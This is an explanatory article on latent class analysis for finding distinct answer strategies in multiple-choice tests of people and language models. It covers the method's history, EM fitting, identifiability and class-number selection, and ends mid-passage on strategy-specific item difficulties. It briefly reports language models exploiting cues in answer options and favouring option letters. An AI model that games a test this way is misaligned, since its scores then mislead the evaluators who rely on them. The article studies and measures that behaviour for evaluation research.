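# Latent class analysis of multiple-choice answers: finding distinct answer strategies in tests of people and of language models

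## Answer patterns, hidden groups and local independence

Latent class analysis is a statistical method for finding unrecorded groups among people or other respondents from their answers alone. The analyst examines whether a few groups, each with its own typical answers, could have produced the data. Sociologists devised the method for attitude surveys. Educational researchers later used it, with various extensions, to separate pupils who solve the same problems in different ways. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, now take many multiple-choice tests, and analysts can examine whether their answers also come from a few distinct groups.

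Total scores are a poor guide to which questions a test-taker answered correctly. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A variant of the small language model Phi-3 got 3,253 questions right (56.5%), and a 70-billion-parameter Llama that the company DeepSeek had retrained got 3,239 right (56.2%). Yet exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 of the questions, the Phi-3 variant on 1,086 and the DeepSeek version on 1,072.

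The number of disagreements between two respondents cannot show whether they worked differently. Two identical respondents would also disagree sometimes if their answers depended partly on luck, and on a question where each had an even chance of being right, they would disagree half the time. Disagreements become informative when they follow a pattern. Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench Hard task, describes a chain of people who vouch for or accuse one another and asks whether the last of them tells the truth. A language model called BgGPT was right on all 122 questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose correct answer is "No". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Their scores are close, 122 and 128 out of 250, but they have no correct answers in common. BgGPT probably answered "Yes" throughout and Hebrew-Gemma "No", although the records show only whether each answer was right,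 not which answer was chosen. A third language model, calme, was right on 111 of the "Yes" questions and 118 of the "No" questions, which is hard to do without attending to the puzzle.

An item is one multiple-choice question with its answer options. The key is the correct option, and every other option is a distractor. A benchmark is a fixed set of items on which developers compare language models. A respondent is a person or language model that answers the items. The response matrix is the table of those answers, with one row per respondent and one column per item. Each cell holds either the option chosen or only a 1 for right and a 0 for wrong. Luo and colleagues used a matrix of 1s and 0s with nearly 7.8 million cells.

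### Recording a language model's answer

A pupil answers a multiple-choice question by ticking a box, but with a language model the evaluator has to decide what counts as the answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator can let the model write a reply and record the letter it gives, or skip the reply and record whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" is most probable as the first token. A variation on the second method compares the probabilities of the options' full wording instead of their letters.

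The letter a model writes often differs from its most probable first token. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for six language models of the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, they disagreed on 51.4% of items for the smallest Llama 2. That model's accuracy was 41.0% by the written letter and 34.9% by the first token. For Mixtral, the strongest of the Mistral family in the comparison, they disagreed on 9.0% of items. The wording of the instructions could also produce a preference for a letter. When the prompt for a set of opinion questions included a sample answer, "C", the first-token method recorded C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2. With a strict instruction and no sample answer, it recorded C 32.1% of the time.

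The first token of a reply can match an option letter without being the model's answer, sometimes because of grammar. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article. The written answer seems to be the safer record. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that when the written answer and the first-token choice disagreed, the written answer was more stable under rewording of the question. It is also often the only record available. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, lists Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and two reasoning systems among those whose option probabilities an outside evaluator could not obtain.

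Luo and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only whether they scored the option letters or the options' wording. Items with the same correct letter clustered more strongly under letter scoring. A group found in a response matrix may therefore partly reflect how the answers were scored.

### Readers of two journals

*Latent Structure Analysis*, a 1968 textbook by Paul Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry, illustrates the central idea of latent class analysis with a simple example. A survey asks 1,000 people whether they read journal A and whether they read journal B.

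| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 260 | 240 | 140 | 360 | 1,000 |
| Higher education | 240 | 160 | 60 | 40 | 500 |
| Lower education | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 500 |

In the top row, 52% of the 500 people who read A also read B, compared with 28% of the 500 who do not, so the two habits are associated. Half the sample reads A and 40% reads B, so if the habits were unrelated, we would expect 200 people to read both, but 260 people in the survey did.

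Splitting the sample by education removes the association in both halves. Among the better educated, 60% read B, whether they read A (240 of 400) or not (60 of 100). Among the less educated, 20% read B, again whether or not they read A. The association appeared in the whole sample only because better-educated people were more likely to read each journal.

If the survey had not asked about education, the association between reading the two journals would still suggest that the sample mixes at least two groups of people. A person's answers would also still be evidence of which group they belong to, since 240 of the 260 people who read both journals are in the better-educated half, compared with only 40 of the 360 who read neither. Latent class analysis infers this kind of unobserved split from the associations between answers. Two questions are too few to determine the split, so real applications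 use more.

A latent class is a hidden group of respondents who share the same answer probabilities on every item. The list of those probabilities is its class profile. In the example the better-educated class has the profile 0.8 for journal A and 0.6 for journal B, and the other class has 0.2 and 0.2. Local independence is the assumption that, within a class, answers to different items are statistically independent, so that knowing one answer is no help in predicting another. With y₁ for the answer to item 1, y₂ for the answer to item 2 and so on, and c for the class:

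P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c) × … × P(yₙ | c)

The left side is the probability that a member of class c gives a particular row of answers, and the right side is the product of the entries in the class profile. For a better-educated person, the probability of reading both journals is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 240 people in 500. "Local" means within a class. As Andrich (1991) explains in *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis*, the zero correlation holds among people at the same point and need not hold in the sample as a whole. Any association that remains within a class is called local dependence, and analysts have tests for it.

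Lazarsfeld and Henry called local independence an axiom, and it is the only part of the method that defines what a class is. A class therefore need not correspond to anything an investigator would recognise. The statistician Albert Madansky, in the encyclopedia article *Latent Structure*, warned that the classes may have "no reasonable interpretation, let alone the hoped-for interpretation". The analysis produces a profile for each class, but investigators have to argue for what the profiles mean.

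A four-question survey shows how much two profiles can account for. In the survey, published in 1951, 216 respondents considered four situations in which a general rule conflicts with a personal obligation. The statistician Leo Goodman analysed their answers in the opening chapter of *Applied Latent Class Analysis*, edited by Hagenaars and McCutcheon (2002). He fitted two classes and called them universalistic (inclined to follow the rule) and particularistic (inclined to favour the personal tie). The table gives each class's probability of choosing the rule.

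| Situation | Universalistic class (28% of respondents) | Particularistic class (72%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.993 | 0.714 |
| B | 0.940 | 0.330 |
| C | 0.927 | 0.354 |
| D | 0.769 | 0.132 |

Multiplying down each column gives a probability of choosing the rule all four times of about 0.665 in the universalistic class and 0.011 in the particularistic class. The average of the two, weighted by class size, is 0.194, or 42 of the 216 respondents, which matches the 42 found in the survey. A model without classes, which treats the four answers as independent across the whole sample, predicts about 14.

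### Strategy and ability

Goodman's two classes may differ in degree rather than in kind. One class is more likely to choose the rule in each of the four situations, and both classes choose it most often in A and least often in D. A single scale from less to more universalistic would describe the respondents almost as well as two classes do.

The same doubt arises with tests, because strong and weak pupils who use the same strategy can easily come out as two latent classes. Ability here means a continuous hidden quantity that raises the chance of a correct answer on every item. A strategy is the procedure a respondent uses to reach an answer, such as working from the content, eliminating options or favouring a letter. To tell such cases apart, Andrich calls the difference between classes quantitative if the items keep the same relative difficulty in both and only the overall level shifts,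 and qualitative if the relative difficulties change. BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma differ qualitatively on Web of Lies, since the items that one always gets right are the ones that the other always gets wrong, and extra ability could not turn the first pattern into the second. A qualitative difference does not prove that the strategies differ, however. A respondent who has studied chemistry and one who has studied law will also find different items easy, even if both work from the content.

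The difference matters to evaluators because they read a score as a measure of the ability a benchmark names, such as logical reasoning or medical knowledge. Letter preference, the tendency to choose an option for its label or position regardless of its content, earns marks that don't reflect that ability. On four-option items whose correct answers are spread evenly, always choosing A earns 25%, and giving the same answer to every Web of Lies item earns about half marks. Milder preferences are harder to detect. Luo and colleagues compared two variants of the language model Mistral 7B on 250 items that ask for the humorous edit of a name. The variants scored 109 and 113, but one did roughly 30 percentage points better where the correct answer was A, and the other did roughly 35 points better where it was C. This fits a difference in letter preference, though correctness records alone cannot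 rule out that the A items and the C items differ in content.

Cues in the options are the other concern. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports tests of 27 language models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the options shown. Large language models that could reason after seeing the options scored well above their own free-response results, and the study attributes the gap to information in the options. Eliminating options is a sensible strategy in a test, but a language model can't use it when a doctor or an engineer asks a question with no options attached. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) checks for cues more bluntly. Its prompt withholds the question and asks the language model to pick a letter from the choices alone, using "any strategy necessary", so any score above guessing comes from something other than answering the question.

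Checks like these require the evaluator to suspect a particular shortcut and build an experiment around it. Latent class analysis needs only the response matrix, so it might reveal a group of respondents whose shortcut nobody had thought of. Luo and colleagues used a related method that places respondents and items on a map instead of sorting respondents into classes.

### Origin of the method

Lazarsfeld (1901–1976) took a doctorate in applied mathematics in Vienna and became a sociologist at Columbia University. According to Sills (1987), in *Paul F. Lazarsfeld*, he developed his ideas on latent structure in discussions with the sociologist Samuel Stouffer while consulting for the US War Department during the Second World War. Stouffer had introduced him in 1937 to the two-by-two table, the form in which the journal readers are usually set out. Lazarsfeld published the method in 1950, with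 an example in which three yes-or-no questions were meant to separate ethnocentric soldiers from the rest. The method was hard to apply. Madansky describes a procedure that tried every division of the respondents into two classes, which took four hours for 40 respondents on an IBM 704 computer. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the class sizes and profiles that make the observed answers most probable, was impractical in the 1940s and 1950s. Goodman made it workable in 1974 with what Agresti (2013), in *Some Remarks on Latent Variable Models in Categorical Data Analysis*, identifies as an early use of the EM algorithm, which treats each respondent's class as missing data and repeatedly improves its estimates.

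## How a latent class model is fitted to answers

Analysts usually fit latent class models by maximum likelihood. A profile holds a probability for every option of every item, so it needs more entries when items have several options than it did in Goodman's survey. The analyst also has to decide how many classes to look for and check that the answers can determine the estimates.

### The model equation

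Any of the classes could have produced a given row of answers, so the probability of the row is a sum. Each class contributes its size multiplied by the probability that one of its members would give exactly those answers:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = Σ π(c) × P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c) × … × P(yₙ | c)

The sum Σ runs over the classes, from c = 1 to c = C. π(c) is the share of all respondents who belong to class c, and the C shares add up to 1. There are n items, and yⱼ is the option the respondent chose on item j. P(yⱼ | c) is the probability that a member of class c chooses that option, and within a class the probabilities of an item's options add up to 1.

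The multiplication relies on local independence. Masyn (2013) points out in *Latent Class Analysis and Finite Mixture Modeling* that an analyst could not estimate more than one class if the items were unrelated in the sample, because there would be no associations for classes to explain.

The number of free parameters, meaning the values the analyst has to estimate, is

(C − 1) + C × Σ(Kⱼ − 1)

where Kⱼ is the number of options on item j and this sum runs over the items. The first term is C − 1 because the sizes add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others. For the same reason an item with Kⱼ options needs only Kⱼ − 1 probabilities, and each of the C classes needs its own set. Goodman's two classes and four two-way questions come to 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 parameters. Two classes and five four-option items come to 1 + 2 × 15 = 31, or 11 if the analyst records only right and wrong.

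### One respondent and two classes

In a hypothetical test of five four-option items, the correct answers are A, B, C, D and A. 70% of respondents belong to a content class, whose members choose the correct answer with probability 0.85 and each distractor with probability 0.05. The other 30% belong to a letter class, whose members choose A with probability 0.85 and each other option with probability 0.05, regardless of which option is correct. One respondent answers A, A, C, A, A.

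| Item | Key | Answer | Probability in content class | Probability in letter class | Letter ÷ content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | B | A | 0.05 | 0.85 | 17 |
| 3 | C | C | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1/17 |
| 4 | D | A | 0.05 | 0.85 | 17 |
| 5 | A | A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |

Multiplying down the columns gives about 0.00154 for the content class and 0.0261 for the letter class. Weighted by class size, these become 0.00107 and 0.00783, and their sum, 0.00890, is the probability of this row of answers under the model. The respondent's posterior probability of belonging to the letter class is 0.00783 divided by 0.00890, or 88%, up from 30% before the answers were taken into account.

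The last column shows that items 1 and 5 gave no evidence for either class, because A is the correct answer there and both classes usually choose it. Each choice of A on items 2 and 4 was 17 times as probable in the letter class as in the other class. The correct answer on item 3, C, cancelled one of these factors of 17.

The answers can also be recoded as right, wrong, right, wrong, right. On each of items 2 and 4, a member of the content class is wrong with probability 0.15 and a member of the letter class with probability 0.95. The products become 0.0138 and 0.0326, or 0.00967 and 0.00978 after weighting. The posterior for the letter class falls to 0.50.

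After recoding, each wrong answer on items 2 and 4 favours the letter class by a factor of about 6.3 instead of 17, because the recoding discards the fact that both wrong answers were A. Among respondents who miss one of these items, members of the content class choose A a third of the time and members of the letter class choose it 89% of the time. Another respondent who answers A, C, C, B, A gets the same items right and wrong, so their posterior for the letter class is also 0.50 after recoding. With the letters kept, it is 0.02.

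### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

The worked example took the class sizes and profiles as known. In practice they are unknown, and so is every respondent's class. If the classes were known, estimating the profiles would be a matter of counting, and if the profiles were known, Bayes' rule would give the class probabilities as above. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two calculations:

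1. Choose starting values for the class sizes and all the option probabilities, usually at random.
2. In the expectation step, use the current values to calculate each respondent's posterior probability for each class.
3. In the maximisation step, treat those posteriors as fractions of a respondent and count. A class's new size is its average posterior. Its new probability for an option is the share of its fractional members who chose that option.
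4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops rising noticeably, or until the program reaches a set number of rounds.

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives each respondent's answers, summed over all respondents. It is always negative for data like these, and values nearer zero mean that the model makes the data more probable. A round of EM never lowers the log-likelihood.

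Suppose ten respondents have taken the five-item test, and we use the class sizes and profiles from the worked example as starting values. The expectation step gives the following.

| Answers | Respondents | Posterior for letter class | Fractional members of letter class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, A | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.000 |
| A, C, C, B, A | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| A, A, C, A, A | 2 | 0.879 | 1.759 |
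| A, A, A, A, A | 2 | 0.9995 | 1.999 |
| Total | 10 | | 3.783 |

The new size of the letter class is 3.783 ÷ 10, or about 0.38, up from 0.30. Only the two respondents who answered A throughout chose A on item 3, and their fractional memberships in the class add up to 1.999. The class's new probability of choosing A on that item is therefore 1.999 ÷ 3.783, or about 0.53, down from 0.85. Updating all the other values in the same way raises the log-likelihood from −26.1 to −15.4.

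The next expectation step uses the new values, and the posterior of the two respondents who answered A, A, C, A, A rises from 0.88 to 0.99. After further rounds, the algorithm converges on a letter class of size 0.40 whose members choose A and C equally often on item 3, and the log-likelihood is −14.9. The starting values described a class that favours A on every item. Because a class can change during fitting, the analyst has to interpret it from its final profile.

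Linzer and Lewis's *poLCA*, a package for the statistical language R, fits the model to items with more than two options. It combines EM with the Newton–Raphson method, another iterative way to find a maximum.

### Local maxima, restarts and class numbers

Depending on its starting values, EM may stop at a local maximum of the likelihood instead of the highest one. For the ten respondents above, the solution with a log-likelihood of −14.9 puts the four who chose A on both item 2 and item 4 in one class and the other six in the other. A different start can end with the five respondents who got everything right in one class and everybody else in the other. That solution has a log-likelihood of only −15.3, but EM stops there because no small change to its values improves it. The two solutions would also be interpreted differently, since the first divides respondents by their use of the letter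 A and the second by whether they had a perfect score.

A start also fails if it gives both classes the same profile. Every respondent then gets the same posteriors, so the two updated profiles are again identical and the classes never separate. For the ten respondents, such a run ends at −23.9.

Masyn compares the algorithm to a mountaineer who can see only the nearest footholds, and using many random starts to sending out many mountaineers from different places. The chapter recommends trying at least 50 to 100 widely varied random starts and recording how many reach the best log-likelihood. If many do, the analyst can be more confident that it is the true maximum, although even frequent replication does not prove it. Masyn also suggests comparing the estimates from the solutions with the best and second-best log-likelihoods. Missing the true maximum would do little harm if the profiles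 are nearly the same, but if they differ greatly, as in the example above, the conclusion depends on which solution the program found.

*Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026), an analysis of fictional people written by an AI system, gives a typical record of restarts. The best log-likelihood turned up nine times with four classes and once with five, and the study warns that the five-class solution may be unstable.

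Each restart numbers the classes arbitrarily, so class 1 of one run may be class 3 of the next even when the two solutions are otherwise identical. C classes can be numbered in C × (C − 1) × … × 1 ways, all with the same likelihood. An analyst therefore has to match the classes by their profiles before comparing two runs.

### When the answers determine the parameters

Sometimes the model allows several solutions that fit the data equally well, and more restarts cannot show which is right. In the two-journal survey, the profiles of the better and the less educated reproduce the counts for the whole sample exactly. Two classes of equal size also reproduce them exactly if one has a 0.7 probability of reading each journal and the other has probabilities of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. Both solutions would fit a larger sample with the same proportions equally well.

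A model's parameters are identifiable if different values always imply different probabilities for the answers, ignoring the arbitrary numbering of the classes. A first check is to compare the number of parameters with the number of independent numbers in the data. The journal survey has four possible answer patterns whose shares add up to 1, so it supplies three independent numbers. The two-class model has five parameters, so they are not identifiable from this survey.

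Passing that check is not enough, as Goodman showed with a model of three classes and four items with two possible answers each. The model has 14 parameters, and the 16 possible answer patterns give 15 independent numbers, so it passes. But *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) explains that the probabilities this model can produce vary in only 13 dimensions. Because the model has more parameters than that, infinitely many sets of class sizes and profiles fit equally well.

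In any latent class model, some parameter values cannot be identified from the answers. If two classes have the same profile, respondents can move from one to the other without changing any prediction. Allman and colleagues therefore require only generic identifiability, a weaker condition that allows such exceptions as long as they make up a vanishingly small part of all possible parameter values (a set of measure zero). An analyst is unlikely to meet one in real data.

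Their proof divides the items into three blocks and treats each block as one large item, whose options are all the combinations of answers within it. A theorem by Kruskal about three-way tables then applies. If the three blocks have κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ combinations, the parameters are generically identifiable when

min(C, κ₁) + min(C, κ₂) + min(C, κ₃) ≥ 2C + 2

Goodman's case has three classes, so the right side is 8. Four two-option items form blocks of two, one and one, with 4, 2 and 2 answer combinations, so the left side is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, which is too small. A fifth item raises the left side to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which meets the condition. If every item has κ options, the condition is met when there are at least 2⌈log_κ C⌉ + 1 items, where the brackets mean rounding up.

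| Classes | Two-option items that suffice | Four-option items that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3–4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5–8 | 7 | 5 |
| 9–16 | 9 | 5 |

Almost any test has enough items to meet this standard. But the theorem assumes that local independence holds, that the analyst knows the number of classes, and that the exact probability of every answer pattern is available. Masyn notes that if the analyst drops local independence entirely and lets every pair of items be associated within a class, a model with two or more classes is no longer identifiable without some other restriction.

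The third assumption fails in every real sample. Even if a model is identifiable in theory, its likelihood on the data can be nearly flat or have many peaks of about the same height. Masyn lists the warning signs: many starts never converge, few starts reach the best likelihood, a class shrinks towards zero, or two classes have nearly the same profile. The usual remedies are to fit fewer classes, drop items or merge rarely chosen options. Merging loses information about which option was chosen, as happened in the worked example when every distractor was coded as "wrong".

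### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class can never lower the highest attainable log-likelihood, so the best fit alone would always favour more classes. Analysts usually fit one class, then two, then three and so on, and compare the results with criteria that charge for extra parameters. The two most familiar are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

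AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × d

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + d × ln N

Here d is the number of free parameters, N is the number of respondents, and lower values of AIC and BIC are better. With five four-option items, another class adds 16 parameters. In a sample of 1,000, AIC favours the extra class if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 16, while BIC requires a rise of more than about 55. BIC therefore tends to select fewer classes than AIC.

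The penalty for adding a class depends heavily on the number of items. In Luo and colleagues' matrix of right and wrong answers, each extra class would add 5,762 parameters, more than four for every language model in the matrix.

The other common approach is a significance test. The natural statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the larger and smaller models. Analysts can't compare it with a standard chi-square distribution here, as they can in many settings, because the conditions for that result don't hold. A three-class model becomes a two-class model when the size of the third class is zero, and the third class's profile can then take any values without affecting the fit.

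The bootstrap likelihood-ratio test replaces the standard distribution with simulation. To compare two classes with three, the analyst fits both models and records the statistic. The computer then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted two-class model, fits both models to each, and records the statistic. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means that an improvement this large would rarely occur by chance if there were only two classes. Any of these fits can stop at a local maximum, so a technical note for the statistics program Mplus explains how to set random starts for the artificial data sets as well.

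Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén (2007), in *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis*, tested these tools on simulated data, where the right number of classes is known. They used samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 and three kinds of model, including latent class analysis. BIC did best among the information criteria, and the bootstrap test indicated the number of classes very consistently across all three kinds of model. Many later analyses cite this study to justify preferring BIC.

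*Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?* reports that Steinley and Brusco later found that fit indices including BIC chose the correct number of clusters only 42% of the time, even with 1,000 cases. They studied model-based clustering, which is closely related to latent class analysis, so the figure may not apply exactly. The same article reports recommended minimum sample sizes for this family of methods ranging from slightly under 300 to 1,000, but few of these recommendations have direct evidence for ordinary latent class analysis. *Power analysis for the bootstrap likelihood ratio test* found that class separation, or how much the classes differ, plays a dominant role in the sample size the test needs. Two classes with similar profiles can therefore be missed in a sample that would easily reveal two very different ones.

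The Lo–Mendell–Rubin test is quicker than the bootstrap but has performed worse. It approximates the distribution of the statistic with a formula that two widely used programs implement differently. For the same comparison of two classes with three on one teaching data set, one program gave a p-value of 0.15 and the other gave a value below 0.001. In the study of AI-generated personas, the test gave p < 0.001 for every added class, so it did not help in choosing the number of classes.

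The criteria often conflict in real data. For the personas, BIC was lowest at four classes and AIC at five, and the study followed BIC. In *Advancing clustering methods in physics education research* (2025), the bootstrap test supported four classes, but the article presents three. *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (2026), which sorts survey respondents by their answers about computer security projects, chose four classes although BIC rose with each class after the second. It attributes the rise to the many parameters that each class added. The criteria can also still be falling at the largest number of classes tried. *Zero Replacement and Latent Profiles in Short Media Diaries* (2026) repeats the usual advice for that case, to look for the point where the fall levels off.

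Analysts also consider the size of the smallest class, again without a fixed rule. The network survey treated a class of 18 people (4.5% of the sample) as a reason against its five-class solution, while the persona study kept a class of 2.1%. Because so much is left to judgement, a published number of classes is hard to assess unless the paper also reports the results for one class fewer and one class more.

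All of these comparisons are relative, and the best of several models may still describe the data badly. Masyn's chapter sets out a direct check, which compares the observed number of respondents with each answer pattern, f, with the number the model predicts, f̂:

G² = 2 × Σ f × ln(f ÷ f̂)

The sum runs over the answer patterns, and G² is zero when every prediction is exact. For the two-class model of Goodman's survey, an analyst can compare G² with the chi-square distribution with 16 − 9 − 1 = 6 degrees of freedom. This comparison is unreliable when many patterns are rare. Five four-option items allow 1,024 patterns and twenty allow about a trillion, so on a long test nearly every respondent has a unique pattern. Masyn suggests examining the most common patterns individually, but a long test may not have any common patterns.

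### How certain the classification is

The fitted model gives each respondent a posterior probability of belonging to each class. Analysts often assign respondents to their most probable class, which hides how uncertain the assignment is. In one of Masyn's examples, a person with posteriors of 0.95, 0.05 and 0 and another with 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 are both assigned to class 1.

Relative entropy summarises this certainty for the whole sample:

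E = 1 − Σ(−p × ln p) ÷ (N × ln C)

The sum runs over every respondent's posterior p for every class. E is 1 if each respondent belongs to one class with certainty, and 0 if the posteriors are spread evenly over the classes. For a single respondent with posteriors of 0.88 and 0.12, as in the worked example, E is about 0.47. Recoding the answers as right or wrong lowers it to almost 0.

High entropy does not show that a model fits. In the example with ten respondents, entropy was already 0.88 at the starting values, where the log-likelihood was a poor −26.1. At both peaks, where the log-likelihoods were −14.9 and −15.3, every respondent belongs to one class with certainty, so entropy is exactly 1 for two solutions that sort the respondents differently. An accurate model can also have low entropy. If the content class and the letter class were real but the analyst knew only which answers were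 right and wrong, the correct posterior for a respondent could be 0.50.

Entropy is no better as a guide to the number of classes, because adding classes may itself shift entropy in either direction. Masyn writes that it was never meant for that purpose, because uncertainty can grow by chance as classes are added. *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* warns of the opposite effect, with entropy tending to rise mechanically as the number of classes grows.

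Its proper use is to judge whether individual assignments are reliable enough to act on. An overall average can hide one badly defined class, so Masyn also describes a check for each class, which averages the posterior probabilities of belonging to that class across everyone assigned to it. A common rule of thumb is that this average should be at least 0.70 in every class. When assignments are less certain, later analyses can account for the uncertainty, as the persona study did by using a method that allows for classification error to relate class membership to other characteristics.

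## Telling a different strategy from a different level of ability

All members of a latent class share one profile, so respondents who use the same strategy but differ in ability can be split across several classes. The first classes an analysis finds often only separate strong, middling and weak respondents, and any difference in strategy appears only when the analyst adds more classes.

### Ordered and crossing profiles

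Suppose pupils can solve a three-item test by either of two strategies. Item 1 is the easiest for users of strategy 1 and the hardest for users of strategy 2, and item 3 is the other way round. Each strategy has strong and weak users, which makes four classes. The table gives each class's chances of a correct answer.

| Item | Strategy 1, strong | Strategy 1, weak | Strategy 2, strong | Strategy 2, weak |
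|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Two profiles cross if each class does better than the other on some items. Strong users of strategy 1 do better than weak users of strategy 1 on all three items, so their profiles are ordered. If classes differed only in a single ability, and more of it always helped, every pair of profiles would be ordered. Crossing profiles are therefore evidence that classes differ in kind, not just in level of ability. The profiles of the strong users of the two strategies cross, because strategy 1 users do better on item 1 and strategy 2 users do better on item 3, although their average scores are the same.

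However, two classes with ordered profiles may still use different strategies. Strong users of strategy 1 do at least as well on every item as weak users of strategy 2. The difference in strategy shows only in the relative difficulty of the items for each group.

### A physics test

Rost, in *Rasch Models in Latent Classes* (1990), analysed the answers of 869 adults aged 20 to 40 to ten physics items. The analysis began with an item response model, a statistical model that gives the probability of an answer from the respondent's ability and the item's properties. In the Rasch model, one of the simplest, each item has a single property, its difficulty:

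P(correct on item j) = exp(θ − β(j)) ÷ (1 + exp(θ − β(j)))

Here θ is the respondent's ability and β(j) is the difficulty of item j, on the same scale. A respondent whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The table above follows this formula, with an ability of 1 for strong users and −1 for weak users, and item difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in one order or the other.

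The Rasch model gives each item a single difficulty for everybody, so difficulty estimates from high scorers and low scorers should differ only by chance. On the physics test they differed by more than that. The statistic that measures the disagreement was 63, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Six of the ten items fitted the model badly, so dropping one or two would not have solved the problem.

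Ordinary latent class analysis suggested the reason. With up to three classes, the profiles were ordered. With four, the top and bottom classes changed little, but the middle class split into two whose profiles crossed. One did better on five items, which Rost renumbered 1 to 5, and the other did better on five more, renumbered 6 to 10. Items 1 to 5 tested more theoretical knowledge, such as that a perpetual-motion machine would not work. Items 6 to 10 were more practical, and one required a circuit diagram for two lamps.

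An analyst who stopped at three classes would have concluded that these adults differed only in how much physics they knew. Rost considered this pattern typical of achievement and attitude data, in which the first three or four classes usually reflect differences in degree.

### The mixed Rasch model

Rost's solution was to let ability vary within each class, so that a new class has to earn its place by a different order of difficulty. The result is a mixture item response model, meaning an item response model whose item properties differ between latent classes:

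P(correct on item j) = Σ π(c) × exp(θ(c) − β(j, c)) ÷ (1 + exp(θ(c) − β(j, c)))

The sum runs over the classes, and π(c) is again the size of class c. θ(c) is the respondent's ability as a member of class c, and β(j, c) is the difficulty of item j in that class. With one class, this is the ordinary Rasch model. If all members of the same class have the same ability, it is the ordinary latent class model. *Psychometric Modeling to Identify Examinees’ Strategy Differences during Testing* describes a new class as a group for people whose answers do not fit the item difficulties of their current class.

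Rost could fit the model without estimating anyone's ability. Among members of a class who got r items right, the probability of a particular row of answers is

P(row | r, c) = exp(−S) ÷ Σ exp(−S′)

where S is the total difficulty, in class c, of the items that the respondent got right. The sum on the right covers every possible row with r correct answers, and S′ is the corresponding total for each. Ability has dropped out of the formula. In the three-item example, consider pupils who use strategy 1 and get exactly one of items 1 and 3 right. The odds that it was item 1 are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, for strong and weak pupils alike. With strategy 2 the same odds favour item 3.

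Among people with the same total score, the only evidence about a person's class is therefore which items they got right. Someone who gets every item right, or every item wrong, provides no such evidence. In the physics data, 150 people solved no items and 8 solved all of them, so Rost left 18% of the sample unclassified. A benchmark on which most language models score close to 100% would have the same problem.

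With two classes, the mixed Rasch model reproduced the split that had appeared in plain latent class analysis only with four. The theoretical class held 46% of the sample and the practical class 36%, and each had its own spread of ability. But the plain four-class model still had the better AIC. It uses 43 parameters to the mixed model's 37, so its log-likelihood must have been more than 6 points higher. Rost took this as a sign that the Rasch model did not quite hold even within the two classes.

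The physics result also falls short of showing two strategies, since the two classes may simply have learned different parts of physics.

Rost tested the method on simulated data, including one data set of 1,800 artificial respondents in two equal groups, with the ten item difficulties in opposite orders. These differences cancelled out across the whole sample, where each item had between 879 and 922 correct answers, so the two groups could not be detected from the overall success rates. Starting from random values, the program recovered both sets of difficulties and put about 45% of respondents in each class. The remaining 9% had all or none of the items right.

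Another simulated data set added a group of guessers, who made up a third of the sample and found every item about equally hard. When Rost fitted only two classes, the guessers mixed with the other two groups and distorted the difficulty estimates, especially for the smaller group. With three classes, the program separated all three groups.

### Strategies specified in advance

Rost's program needed no hypothesis about which items would be easy in which class. Robert Mislevy and Norman Verhelst instead start from a psychological theory of each strategy in *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies*, a 1987 report that appeared in the journal *Psychometrika* in 1990. They use the theory to work out which items should be hard for people who use that strategy. They then estimate from the answers how common each strategy is, how able its users are, and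 how likely it is that a given person used it.

They illustrate the idea with spatial items, in which test-takers compare a figure with a rotated one. One strategy is to rotate the figure mentally, which gets harder as the angle grows. Another is to compare the figures feature by feature, which gets harder when the features that distinguish them are hard to notice. The difficulties below are invented to show how the method works.

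| Item | Angle | Telling feature | Difficulty when rotating | Difficulty when comparing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | Obvious | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Small | Subtle | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | Large | Obvious | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | Large | Subtle | 1 | 1 |

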